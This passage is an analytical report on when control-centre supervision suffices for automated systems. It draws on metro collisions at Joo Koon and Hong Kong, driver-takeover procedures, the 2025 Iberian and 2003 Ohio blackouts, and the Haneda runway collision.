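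The two collisions only weakly support that doubt, because existing procedures covered both situations and staff left out steps. A simple rule can also cover faults that nobody foresaw. The rule "If we don't know where a train is, no other train moves towards it" works whatever the cause of the fault, and would have prevented both crashes. But it makes passengers wait longer, and some may leave a stopped train by themselves. SkyTrain's rule that only one train at a time could be driven by hand had that effect in 2014.

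### What Helsinki's drivers did unnoticed

A procedure can replace only the work its writers know about. When Helsinki planned to make its metro driverless by the end of 2014, Karvonen, Aaltonen and colleagues (2011), in *Hidden roles of the train driver*, studied what the drivers did besides driving. They interviewed 12 drivers and traffic controllers, rode with four drivers on normal shifts, discussed unclear episodes with staff in a workshop and analysed the incident log for 2006 to 2010.

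Passengers pulled emergency handles more than twice a week on average, and the driver or a guard dealt with each case on the spot. Drivers also fixed minor door faults and watched for passengers who might need more time at the doors. One driver had made an emergency stop when a truck fell from a bridge onto the track. The newer trains gave many false alarms, which drivers recognised because they always came at the same places. On a driverless line, these alarms would go to controllers who might not recognise them as false. Drivers also told each other about faults when they changed shifts, every two hours or so.

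The study was small and did not compare Helsinki with a line that was already driverless. The metro company chose the participants, who had reason to defend their jobs. The study's list of tasks is therefore more reliable than its warning that automation could reduce safety. Other cities have found substitutes for some of these tasks, such as platform doors and track sensors. Helsinki had decided against sensors because of its winters, and under its plan a train would not have stopped for a person on the track.

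The project stopped after mounting technical difficulties, according to Railway Gazette, and the plan was never carried out. Railway International's *CAF to Modernise Helsinki Metro Signalling with CBTC* describes a replacement system that will keep drivers in the cab but have trains turn round unattended at the ends of the line.

### Driving from a distance

Remote driving could spare passengers the wait for a driver to reach the train. A staff member at a desk would watch the track through the train's camera and drive the train to the next station. Tokyo's controllers tried something similar after the 2021 earthquake, at no more than 5 km/h, without knowing that the train had derailed.

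Cogan and Milius (2023), in *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system*, tested a remote-control desk in a simulator. Thirteen students who knew about railways drove a failed automatic train about 9 km at 40 km/h, once with a standard driver's console and once with a joystick. They generally liked the system. In a later round that included professionals, train drivers were more cautious about it than signallers and students were. The tests measured people's opinions of the desk, not how often drivers would have hit something, and they left out accidents and other situations that put passengers in immediate danger.

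Cogan and Milius also list problems found in earlier work. The picture arrives late, the camera's view is narrow, and distances are hard to judge on a screen. At 40 km/h a train covers 11 metres a second, so every half second of delay adds more than 5 metres to the distance it needs to stop. Cogan and Milius suggest the permitted speed might depend on the delay in the connection.

Ports already use remote control for container cranes. In the crane studies collected in Karvonen (2019), *User Experience Goals in Human-Centred Design of Safety-Critical Systems*, remote operators lost some of the feel of weight and speed and had to learn new ways of judging distance. The researchers warned of a "game effect", in which someone at a screen loses their sense of the danger at the crane. These operators worked their cranes all day, but a metro's remote drivers would be needed only occasionally.

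A small team of remote drivers could partly solve that problem. If six of them handled the 24 recoveries in the example above, each would do four a year, plus any drills. But remote driving needs a working link to the train. In Kuala Lumpur the failed computers also linked the train to the control centre, so a remote driver would have needed a separate connection.

### Paris Line 4's planned mixture

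Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur had to mix automatic and manual operation without warning. Paris planned to do so when it converted Line 4, its second-busiest metro line, while keeping it open to passengers.

The line moved to a new control centre in 2020, according to Railway Gazette, so controllers had about two years there before any driverless train ran with passengers. From mid-June 2022, the operator ran automatic trains at quiet times without passengers and with a supervisor aboard (RATP, 2024). In September 2022, four driverless trains joined the driven ones in normal service. Evening and weekend service became fully automatic in May 2023, and all service did on 17 December.

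Each stage limited what an error could affect. A fault in the first months would have involved an empty train or one of four, and most trains still had a driver. Controllers also learned to deal with driverless trains while few of them were running. But mixing trains made control harder, because the system had to adapt its commands to three types. According to Trackopedia, the conversion caused no major disruption to traffic, which is good evidence of careful planning but does not show how staff handled individual failures.

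Shanghai's Line 10 moved to unstaffed trains more slowly. Five years after it became fully automatic, it still had a driver on every passenger train, who watched from the cab at peak times and walked through the cars at quieter ones. In August 2019 it began running 4 of its 37 trains between the depot and the stations with nobody aboard. Keeping drivers on the trains costs money, but they can take over at once.

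### Features of a sound takeover procedure

The most important requirement is that nobody lifts a block on the track until the train it protects has reappeared on the controllers' screens or a person beside the train has confirmed its position. On a driverless line, software could enforce this by refusing to release the block while a train is missing, with a separate authorisation for cases where the screen is wrong. Controllers under pressure also clear trains too early on lines with drivers. In December 2023 a Beijing dispatcher cleared a train to leave while the track ahead was still congested. The collision that followed left 130 people with fractures, according to Caixin's *Snow and Human Error Caused Beijing Subway Collision, Investigation Finds* (2024), which also reports mistakes by the driver and poor preparation for snow.

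A driver taking over should move the train a short distance, read out the next track marker and wait for the controller to confirm the direction. This takes perhaps a minute. After Kuala Lumpur's collision, the committee recommended regular checks of the markers and powerful torches for reading them. It also recommended a checklist shared with the control centre and two hostlers on any train driven by hand in a tunnel, one of them responsible only for safety, as Astro Awani reports. The second hostler is the hardest of these to provide. SkyTrain's 40 to 45 front-line staff, working in pairs, could reach at most 22 trains at once, on a line that ran up to 58. After a large stoppage, one hostler per train and a strictly enforced low speed may be better.

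Controllers should also explain unusual orders, so that drivers know what to look for, such as a train ahead. On a July night in 2016, a Helsinki controller gave a test train's driver an exceptional signal without saying why, and the train hit another parked near the points at Itäkeskus station. Nobody was hurt, but the damage cost about €626,000, according to the official summary, *Collision of metro trains in Itäkeskus, Helsinki, on 27 July 2016* (2023).

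The Malaysian committee also recommended regular recertification for hostlers and controllers, and simulations to test the procedures. The two groups should train together, with the hostler in a real tunnel and the controller at a real desk, because the failure in Kuala Lumpur was in the communication between them.

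## When is supervision from a control centre enough?

A few people in a control centre can run a metro with no staff on its trains, provided that they rarely have to intervene and never have to do so within seconds. This depends on seven conditions, most of which concern the trains and track more than the control-centre staff.

| Condition | How a metro usually meets it | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
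| Closed environment | Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep other traffic and most people off the track | Dubai, 2024: a flood closed stations on both lines |
| Known failure types | Engineers list the ways equipment can fail and design a response to each | Yokohama, 2019: the design made no allowance for a broken direction wire |
| Failures that show themselves | A broken rail makes a track section appear occupied | Washington, 2009: a train vanished from the system and nobody noticed |
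| Automatic safe state | Trains stop when they lose contact with the control computers | Washington, 2015: a stopped train filled with smoke |
| Enough time for people to act | Equipment handles whatever happens within seconds | Yokohama, 2019: the train hit the buffer after 8 seconds |
| Staff who can reach the site | Roaming staff work close to the stations | Vancouver, 2014: passengers left stopped trains and walked along the track |
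| Behaviour that changes only through approved updates | The software stays the same from one update to the next | Singapore, 2017, and Hong Kong, 2019: new signalling let trains collide |

### The track, the equipment and the staff

A closed environment makes the other conditions easier to meet, because fewer things can go wrong. In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues compared automated rail, road, sea and air transport. They link the good safety record of unstaffed metros to a restricted operating envelope. The lines typically run underground, meet little or no other traffic and have barriers at the platforms.

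Driverless shuttle buses on Norwegian roads also follow a fixed route, and in trials they averaged only 15 km/h with an operator aboard. Snow, fog, roadside plants and lamp posts still interfered with their sensors, and a passing cyclist could cause a bus to stop abruptly. At a Norwegian hospital, 21 automatic carts follow set paths through the building. Each makes about 15 emergency stops a year, and an operator is always on duty to deal with blocked routes.

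These comparisons make the case for a closed track plausible but do not measure its effect. Hoem and colleagues found no accident rates for unstaffed metros adjusted for distance travelled. They relied partly on newspaper reports and wrote that there had been no reported accidents, although the Yokohama accident had injured 17 people in 2019.

Engineers can design a response only to failures they have thought of. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that in Yokohama the railway company, the train builder and the equipment maker had not agreed clearly enough on the basic concept and specifications, and had not searched thoroughly for hazards before designing the train. Other Japanese operators already guarded against the same failure, but this knowledge had not reached the people who needed it.

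Even a well-known type of failure can go undetected. The usual remedy is to make the system stop when it receives no signal, as with most track circuits, so that an otherwise hidden fault causes a noticeable delay.

Staff near the track matter for reliability on ordinary days as well as for safety in emergencies. Singapore had run driverless lines since 2003, but in 2018 it put staff back on most of those trains, according to Hoem and colleagues. Someone on board can examine a fault at once and, if necessary, use the train to push a disabled one out of the way, while a driver who has to travel to the train takes longer.

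### The time test

People in a control centre can prevent harm only if:

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

The time available to intervene runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when a command can still help. For a moving train, that moment comes before the impact because the train needs room to brake. In Yokohama, it came about 5 seconds after the train set off in the wrong direction, so only an automatic stop could have helped.

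Even a driver at the controls can take several seconds to brake. In September 2019 an express on an ordinary railway in Yokohama hit a truck, killing the truck driver and injuring 77 people on the train. The train driver had to apply the emergency brake within 1.8 seconds of the flashing stop signal coming into view, according to Jiji Press' *非常ブレーキ「1.8秒以内」 現場前の信号、反応「困難」* (2021), but applied the ordinary brake after about 4 seconds. Poles may have hidden some of the flashes, so the delay is not a pure measure of reaction time. But the driver was facing the signal, whereas a controller first has to find the right train on a screen.

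Suppose a controller takes 10 seconds to notice an alarm, 20 to find the right camera and understand what it shows, 5 to decide and 5 to send a command, for a total of 40 seconds. If three alarms arrive together and the controller deals with them one at a time, the last train waits two minutes. On these figures, equipment has to handle anything that can do harm in less than about two minutes.

A stalled train leaves controllers much more time. In Vancouver, some passengers started walking out after about half an hour, which was long enough for controllers to speak to them and send staff. But controllers may not use the time well. In Kuala Lumpur, they had 20 minutes after the failed train stopped and still cleared another train into its path.

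### Why nobody approves each departure

Since controllers cannot step in within seconds, a cautious designer might make the trains wait for them instead. This would put a human in the loop, with every train standing at the platform until a controller approved its departure. On a line with 30 trains that each make 30 departures an hour, the controllers would have to approve:

30 × 30 = 900 departures an hour, or one every 4 seconds

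Suppose a line runs a train every 2 minutes, and a round trip takes 60 minutes with 30 stops. If each approval takes 10 seconds because the controller checks the platform camera, the approvals would take 2.5 hours of work in every hour, so at least three people would have to do them full time. The round trip would take 65 minutes, and the line would need 33 trains instead of 30 to keep the same frequency.

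The extra cost would improve safety very little. If one departure in a million were unsafe, a controller who reviewed 300 an hour for six hours a day would see one they should refuse about every 550 working days. The vigilance experiments suggest that few people would still be looking carefully by then.

On GoA2 lines, a driver on each train approves every departure, so a line with 30 trains has 30 drivers. Each driver has about two minutes between departures and is close enough to check the doors.

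Human approval suits rare actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as restoring power near a stopped train or releasing a block on the track. If these actions come up only a few times a month, a delay of a few minutes matters little. The person approving also needs information that the equipment lacks. After the 2021 earthquake in Tokyo, controllers decided to restore the power without knowing that a train had derailed, so human approval gave no protection.

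### Joo Koon, 2017

In November 2017 two trains collided at Joo Koon station on Singapore's East-West Line. Both had drivers, but the failure was in train protection, which driverless lines depend on completely.

The line was moving from an old signalling system to a new one made by Thales. Only the newest section, a 7.5 km extension, ran under the new system. Elsewhere the old system controlled the trains while the new one ran in the background to collect data. Trains switched between the two systems at Pioneer station. Each system keeps a safe zone around every train, which Singapore's transport authorities call a protective bubble.

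On the morning of 15 November, one train lost four protections in turn. Land Transport Guru, a website about Singapore's transport, describes the sequence in detail in *CBTC Implementation Part 2 Train Collision*.

| Protection | Where the train lost it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The new system's bubble | Leaving the depot | Faulty equipment on the train could not communicate with the trackside |
| A substitute bubble for trains that cannot communicate | A set of points near Clementi | Engineers had not finished converting the points, and the new system registered them as permanently moving |
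| The old system's bubble | Pioneer | The train switched to the new system as planned |
| A "closed track" at the platform | Joo Koon | The driver shut the platform doors after the passengers had got off |

The train travelled for almost two hours and 49 stations without either of the new system's bubbles, according to *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers*, a blog post by the Singaporean opposition politician Giam. The old system still protected it, and the driver could not see the new system's instruments on that part of the line. At Pioneer the driver saw that something was wrong and reported it immediately. Controllers decided to withdraw the train and had it driven by hand to Joo Koon, at no more than 18 km/h, to let the passengers off.

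The following train, running automatically with 517 passengers, stopped 36 metres behind the faulty train, according to The Straits Times (2017). When the platform doors closed at 8:20 am, the new system treated the track as clear and the following train moved off. About 10 seconds later it hit the faulty train at 16 km/h, Malay Mail (2017) reported. The collision injured 37 people.

At that speed, a train braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 10 metres to stop, so the driver had roughly 8 seconds to act. That is enough time to press a button, but not much time to work out that a train moving off by itself, as automatic trains always do, is about to hit something. The staff had learned in training that at least one bubble would always remain. Khaw (2018) confirmed in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* that neither the control centre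 nor the drivers knew the protection could disappear. He added that a driver who had known could have switched to manual driving or pressed the emergency stop.

The controllers had longer to act, because the driver had reported the fault before leaving Pioneer. They could have kept the following train at the previous station for a few minutes, but had no reason to think it necessary. The Land Transport Authority's *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents* concluded that the actions of the operator, SMRT, had not caused the collision. That is fair to the staff, who followed their training. But the training was based on the designers' understanding of the system, and Thales had not anticipated this sequence of faults. A rule to hold the next train whenever the one ahead has a signalling fault would have prevented the collision, even though nobody understood the fault.

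The day before the accident, Thales had connected the background part of the new system to the part that controlled trains. According to Land Transport Guru, the system would have formed another bubble around the faulty train if the two parts had stayed separate. The *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018) attributes the failure to the complications of running two signalling systems on one line.

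Thales's long experience elsewhere was only a partial guide. Chua (2019), in *Causes for Joo Koon station, Hong Kong MTR incidents different*, wrote for the Land Transport Authority that Thales had adapted the same family of systems for 86 metros in 40 countries, but that no two were identical because each metro needs its own software logic.

The authority separated the two parts of the line five days after the collision, and passengers took a bus between them. By the end of May 2018 the whole line was using the new system. According to Chua, the average distance between failures on this line and the North-South Line rose from 115,000 train-km in 2017 to 556,000 in 2018. This measures reliability rather than safety, but it suggests that the railway was becoming predictable again. Thales corrected the software and set up a simulation centre in Singapore so that engineers could test changes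 under local conditions before trains used them.

### Hong Kong, 2019

At 2:44 am on 18 March 2019, two trains collided near Central station on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan Line during a drill for a new signalling system. No passengers were aboard, and both drivers left hospital the same day. The official account is the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by the city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD).

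A joint venture of Alstom and Thales supplied the new signalling. A main computer controlled each stretch of the line, and a backup held an identical copy of its data. The operator, MTR, had asked for a reserve computer in case both failed, because it had strict targets for keeping the service running. A reserve that copied everything might also copy the fault that had disabled the other two, so the designers made it rebuild some of its data when it took over.

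This data included the conflict zones, the places where trains on different routes could collide. A programming error made in July 2017 stopped the reserve computer from rebuilding them. When it took over in the drill, it had no record of the conflict zone at the crossover near Central, so it cleared two trains onto the crossover. A train arriving at 19 km/h ran into one leaving at 31 km/h. The driver of the arriving train pressed the emergency stop too late to prevent the collision.

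Without the reserve computer, losing the other two would presumably have stopped the trains. To avoid that disruption, MTR replaced a safe state with an operating mode that nobody had properly tested. EMSD found that the contractor had not fully assessed the risks of the reserve computer or simulated it as thoroughly as possible. The design documents did not mention that it would lack the conflict data, so nothing in them prompted engineers to test for this. After the accident, investigators ran the same software in simulators and reproduced the collision.

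A safety assessor working for MTR reported weaknesses in October 2018. In February 2019 the assessor warned that the chance of an unsafe event was unacceptably high, and repeated the concerns in March. MTR postponed the system's opening by six months but continued the drills. The assessor's task was to certify the system for passenger service, not to judge whether it was ready for test runs. EMSD's consultant, TPD System Asia, found that people had misread a slide presentation as permission for the drills.

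EMSD's experts differed in emphasis. TPD System Asia counted the unresolved warnings as a contributing factor and criticised the pressure to keep to the schedule. Roderick Smith, a railway safety specialist at Imperial College London, noted that nobody had clearly told MTR to stop, and thought it difficult or even impossible to test complex software for every eventuality. The assessor's warnings support Smith's view to some extent, since they concerned the development process and did not identify this error. But doubts about the process were a good reason to start with a simulator and a few slow trains. The drill instead used 34 trains to imitate the rush hour.

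Eight earlier drills had gone smoothly. They covered problems including power failures, broken-down trains and an evacuation of the control centre, but EMSD's list includes no failure of the main and backup computers before the ninth drill, so the earlier successes were no evidence that the reserve computer worked. TPD System Asia concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected the controllers and drivers to do more. EMSD criticised MTR, saying it should avoid relying too heavily on its contractor.

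### When software changes

Between updates, a metro's software responds to the same situation in the same way, so each uneventful day adds to the evidence that it works. An update weakens that evidence because part of the record comes from software no longer in use. In Singapore, a single new connection removed a protection, and in Hong Kong, an error went undetected for 20 months.

Approval alone therefore does not make an update safe. The Hong Kong contractor had issued safety certificates before the drills. Approval should require a written account of every change, tests of normal running and every fallback, and an assessor whose remit includes the trials. After the collision, MTR promised to extend its assessor's remit to trials and to form a committee with the contractor to manage tests on the line.

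Operators have to change the software, because equipment ages and known faults need correcting. Thales could fix the fault behind the Singapore collision only by changing the software again. But an operator can limit how many people depend on a change while it is new. The Hong Kong collision happened at night and involved trains without passengers. When engineers tested another line's signalling outside passenger hours in May 2020, the supervision system blacked out, a train passed a stop signal and the interlocking shut down, as EMSD reported. In Singapore, by contrast, trains full of passengers were running the morning after engineers had connected the two parts of the system.

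For the first weeks after a major change, a driverless line should have more protection than a control centre provides. The operator can put staff aboard, run fewer trains with longer gaps, and have engineers check daily that the protection system is tracking each train. These measures cost money and take time. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022) reported that MTR expected to introduce its new system on the Tsuen Wan Line in 2025 at the earliest and on its other lines by 2029. In 2019, EMSD had given 2026 as the completion date for the whole project.

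### Four modes of oversight

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) offers a general scheme for matching human oversight to the task when critical infrastructure uses artificial intelligence, especially in robots and drones. It adds full automation to the three familiar arrangements of a human in the loop, on the loop or in command.

| Mode | What people do | When Sharma and Pursiainen recommend it | Nearest equivalent on a metro |
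|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation | Routine operation, and corrections too fast for people | Train protection |
| Human on the loop | Monitor, interrupt and take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | Controllers watching the supervision system |
| Human in the loop | Approve an action before it happens | Restoring service and other decisions with serious consequences | Restoring power or releasing a block |
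| Human in command | Set goals, limits, rules and thresholds for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | The timetable, the speed limits and the decision to close a line |

The choice of supervision mode depends on how complex and risky the task is, how serious an error would be, how fast someone must respond, how much information people can take in, and legal and ethical requirements. One system may use several modes at once or switch between them. For transport, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a human on the loop for routine supervision, and a human in the loop or in command for emergencies.

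The first three rows of the table fit metros well. Human in command is harder to place, because people command a metro mostly while it is stable, by setting the timetable and the limits. In an emergency, controllers mainly use powers and procedures that others have already given them.

Sharma and Pursiainen's own definition supports the metro's approach, because limits and thresholds for escalation help in a crisis only if someone has set them beforehand. They also write that stress, information overload and bias impair human judgment in a crisis, which is another reason to decide early. For example, Tokyo's 2023 rule on restoring power after an earthquake binds the controllers on duty even if they are under pressure to move an injured passenger.

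Some crises go beyond any plan, and Sharma and Pursiainen are right that these need people with wider authority. In a flood like Dubai's, a controller responsible for one segment of the line should not have to decide when to stop trains across a whole city. But the authority to make that decision has to exist before the crisis, and people need to know who holds it.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue for the scheme from earlier literature and did not test it in trials or against accident records. Its emphasis on command during crises may also reflect the robots and drones they discuss, which often work in changing surroundings where people cannot set limits in as much detail as on a closed track.

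### Watching what the equipment cannot handle

Meeting all these conditions makes a metro safer but also harder to monitor, as the 1993 complacency experiment suggests. Controllers would be less likely to notice a train protection failure on a more reliable line, which would be a problem if safety depended on their noticing it.

Safety should depend as little as possible on that kind of watching. Limits set in advance also apply to trains that nobody is watching, so controllers can pay little attention to ordinary train movements and concentrate on what the equipment cannot handle, such as crowded platforms, smoke, rising water or a passenger's call for help. People usually have minutes to respond to these problems. Crowds and passenger calls are also common enough to keep controllers in practice.

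Supervision from a control centre is not enough if the limits themselves stop working, as they did at Joo Koon and in Hong Kong. Asking controllers to watch the protection system as well would give them a very hard monitoring task, because a failure might occur only once in a career. Engineers can do this better, using software that searches each day's records for trains that have lost their protection. Managers also have to make sure that someone runs the search. Washington's transit authority could not show that anyone was doing so for its own program.

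A daily search would have been too slow at Joo Koon, where the train lost its protective bubble and crashed the same morning. But the new system was already collecting data in the background, and Giam argued that its logs should show how often bubbles had failed unnoticed. An automatic check of that data could have kept the train from switching to the new system at Pioneer until someone had restored its bubble.

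## Does the arrangement work for power grids and air traffic?

A metro can stop its trains as a fallback. Power grids and air traffic have no equivalent, because shutting down a grid cuts off its customers' power and an aircraft in flight has to keep moving. Control centre staff still supervise both networks, and they depend more than metro controllers do on decisions made hours or years earlier.

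### How a grid stays in balance

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment, because the network itself stores almost none. Any imbalance changes the network's frequency, which in Europe is normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). When a power station fails, the generators still running slow down slightly, and the frequency falls across the whole connected network.

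Nobody in a control centre has to respond in the first seconds. Automatic controllers at the power stations raise output in proportion to the fall. Continental Europe's grid operators keep 3,000 MW in reserve for this and plan to use all of it when the frequency is off by 0.2 Hz, which works out at 15,000 MW per hertz. If a 1,000 MW power station fails, the frequency should therefore fall by no more than about:

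1,000 ÷ 15,000 = 0.067 Hz

Another automatic system brings the frequency back to 50 Hz over the next few minutes. Some newer schemes add a fast response from equipment other than conventional power stations. *Fast frequency response with heterogeneous communication delay management* (2026) models one in which small generators and flexible customers respond to a command from the grid operator.

Protective relays act faster still. A relay measures the current or voltage at a line, transformer or power station and opens a switch when the reading passes a limit, usually within about a tenth of a second of a short circuit. This protects the equipment but can harm the rest of the grid, because when a relay disconnects a power line, the current moves to other lines, which may then overload.

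Control-centre staff work over minutes and hours. They decide which power stations run, switch lines in and out, call on slower reserves and agree exports with neighbouring countries. Their basic rule is that the grid must survive the loss of any one large component. After such a loss, they must rearrange the system so that it could survive another. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff have few automated tools to help them choose, and mostly explore the options through simulation and experience.

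Staff also have to control voltage, which differs from place to place. Voltage tends to rise when power lines carry little current. Large coils called reactors lower it by absorbing reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Generators can absorb it too. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so the equipment has to be near where the voltage is too high.

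### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Excess voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by two members from unaffected countries. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the blackout was the first of its kind and had many interacting causes.

| Time | Event |
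|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second oscillation swings the peninsula against eastern Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants begin to cut output, by about 500 MW in 48 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
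| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens and the blackout is complete |

The Iberian grid collapsed 84 seconds after the first cuts in output and 27 seconds after the Granada disconnection. If the first alarm came with that disconnection, a controller who needs 40 seconds for each alarm would still have been handling it when the power failed. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts voltage automatically could have helped.

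Each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained, because Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that the 500 MW cut removed about 100 megavars of absorption. The Granada disconnection then removed 165 megavars in a single step.

The last automatic defence did not help either. When frequency falls, relays cut off some customers so that the remaining generators can supply the rest. The relays worked as designed, but Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that with fewer customers the lines carried less current, which raised the voltage further. The investigators found that blocking the cuts would not have saved the grid.

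### Decisions before the collapse

In the half hour before the collapse, operators had successfully dealt with a different danger, oscillations in the grid, by reconnecting power lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some reactors. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) puts the number of lines at 11 (Bialek counts 10) and shows that the oscillations, which had almost no damping, began to die away. But each measure also raised the voltage, which was still within its limits afterwards. The operators were following a protocol that the French and Spanish companies shared.

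About ten minutes passed between the end of the second oscillation and the first cuts in output. Operators used some of that time to reconnect reactors, but by 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Staff had to switch the rest by hand and ran out of time. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically. Connecting more reactors in those ten minutes might have helped, but the Spanish operators' screens didn't show that they needed to hurry.

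Plans for the day had also left little margin. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had ten conventional power stations controlling voltage, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant. Operators told a replacement to start, but it was not ready in time. Several of the ten absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Beatriz Corredor, who chairs Red Eléctrica, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had run the system up to 300 times with a similar number of units, according to El Periódico's *Competencia reprocha a Red Eléctrica no haberle avisado antes del apagón* (2026). The plan had usually worked, but that record gives little indication of how close it came to failing on those days.

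Red Eléctrica (2026) says the panel's final report shows no cause attributable to the company and does not list its scheduling among the causes. This supports the company less than it seems to, because ENTSO-E states that the report does not assign responsibility to anyone. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that in the panel's simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. It is a separate question whether Red Eléctrica should have arranged that capacity or the power stations should have provided what they were obliged to.

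Long-standing rules mattered most in the Iberian blackout. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV lines, while plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV. Many had set their relays lower than the rules allowed, so they disconnected while the grid's voltage was still legal. Portugal already required its wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected until the last seconds. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, had asked for a similar rule and was waiting for the regulator's approval, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The regulator approved it in July 2025.

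People had far more time to act after the collapse. Staff restarted some power stations without outside supply and imported power from France and Morocco. Several local restarts failed, and phone systems broke down at power stations and local network companies. Portugal had its grid back by 12:22 am and Spain at about 4 am. Spain's competition regulator has since warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The panel wants realistic restart tests every three years. Vancouver's SkyTrain was also less prepared to restart than to stop.

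### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 2003, which left about 50 million people without power in Ontario and eight US states, began with a failure of awareness at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. Its alarm software stopped working shortly after 2:14 pm. The screens did not show this, and the control-centre staff took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

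Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies phoned to ask about problems that FirstEnergy's operators could not see. The regional coordinator might have warned them, but its analysis software was not working effectively for most of the afternoon because someone had switched off its automatic operation for a repair and forgotten to switch it back on. At 4:05 pm a fourth major line disconnected, and within about eight minutes the blackout had spread across the region.

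The operators had almost two hours between the alarm failure and the point of no return. The US-Canadian task force that investigated concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 pm would have prevented the wider blackout. The region eventually lost about 61,800 MW, so the sacrifice would have been:

1,500 ÷ 61,800 = 2.4%

It is harder to say whether FirstEnergy's staff would have done this even with working alarms. Deliberately blacking out a city to prevent a failure that has not happened takes clear authority and some courage, and an operator who makes the right decision cannot prove afterward that the blackout was necessary.

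The two blackouts call for different remedies. In Spain, the grid lacked automatic voltage control, and better alarms would have changed little in the last minute. In Ohio, a simple check on the alarm software would have given people time to act. The software could send a regular signal to a separate device, which would sound an alarm if the signal stopped. Railway track circuits work on the same principle.

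### Why aircraft cannot wait

An airliner needs speed to stay in the air. A controller can have it circle, but only until its fuel runs low, because a jet is supposed to land with at least 30 minutes of fuel left. The nearest thing to a safe state is keeping aircraft on the ground before takeoff.

Controllers keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (9 km) apart on most en-route radar, or 1,000 feet (300 metres) apart in height. Two jets heading towards each other, each flying at 450 knots, close the gap by 15 nautical miles a minute. If they are 35 nautical miles apart at the same height, the controller has two minutes before they break the 5-mile rule. That is usually enough, because the controller is already watching both jets and can speak to either pilot within seconds.

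If two aircraft still come too close, onboard equipment directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots must follow these instructions even if a controller says the opposite. In 2002, one crew flying over Überlingen, Germany, obeyed the controller instead, and 71 people died in the collision.

Air traffic control reverses the metro's division of work. People keep the aircraft apart, and equipment warns them when they may have missed something. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the system as human-centred, with people bearing final responsibility for safety.

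Gaube and colleagues tested their template, a form on which an organisation writes down who oversees what, on four cases, including air traffic control. They found that filling it in clarified who was responsible. In a control centre, several people are. One controller talks to the aircraft in a block of airspace called a sector, and often a second plans how flights enter and leave it. A supervisor watches the workload, splits a busy sector between more controllers and asks for fewer flights when short of staff. Flow managers then delay departures, sometimes in another country. In the template's terms, the controllers work in real time, while engineers and managers who change the software or procedures carry out systemic oversight.

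Controllers' workload limits how many flights the airspace can take, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain, and splitting sectors helps less and less. Suppose each flight takes a controller 20 seconds for the entry and exit calls, plus 5 seconds for every minute it spends in the sector. A flight that takes 12 minutes to cross needs 80 seconds of work, so one controller could handle at most 45 flights an hour. If the supervisor splits the sector in half between two controllers, each flight needs 50 seconds from each of them, and the limit rises to 72 an hour, which is only 60% more flights with twice the staff.

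### A warning at Haneda

On 2 January 2024 a Japan Airlines airliner landed at Tokyo's Haneda airport and hit a coastguard aircraft standing on the runway. All 379 people on the airliner escaped before fire destroyed it, but five of the six people on the coastguard aircraft died. The controller had cleared the airliner to land and told the coastguard crew to taxi to a holding point beside the runway, adding that they were "number one". Their captain understood this as permission to enter, and the aircraft stood on the runway for about 40 seconds.

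When an aircraft enters a runway on which another is about to land, the controller's screen changes the colour of the runway and the aircraft. The screen showed this warning, without a sound, for about a minute before the collision, but the controller did not notice it.

Gaube and colleagues list three requirements for monitoring: the information must be available, and the person must detect it and interpret it correctly. Only the first was met at Haneda. The controller had time to act on the warning, since an airliner a minute from landing is about 4 km away and its crew can climb away on a one-sentence instruction. Tower controllers have to look out of the window and talk to several crews, so a silent change of colour is easy to miss.

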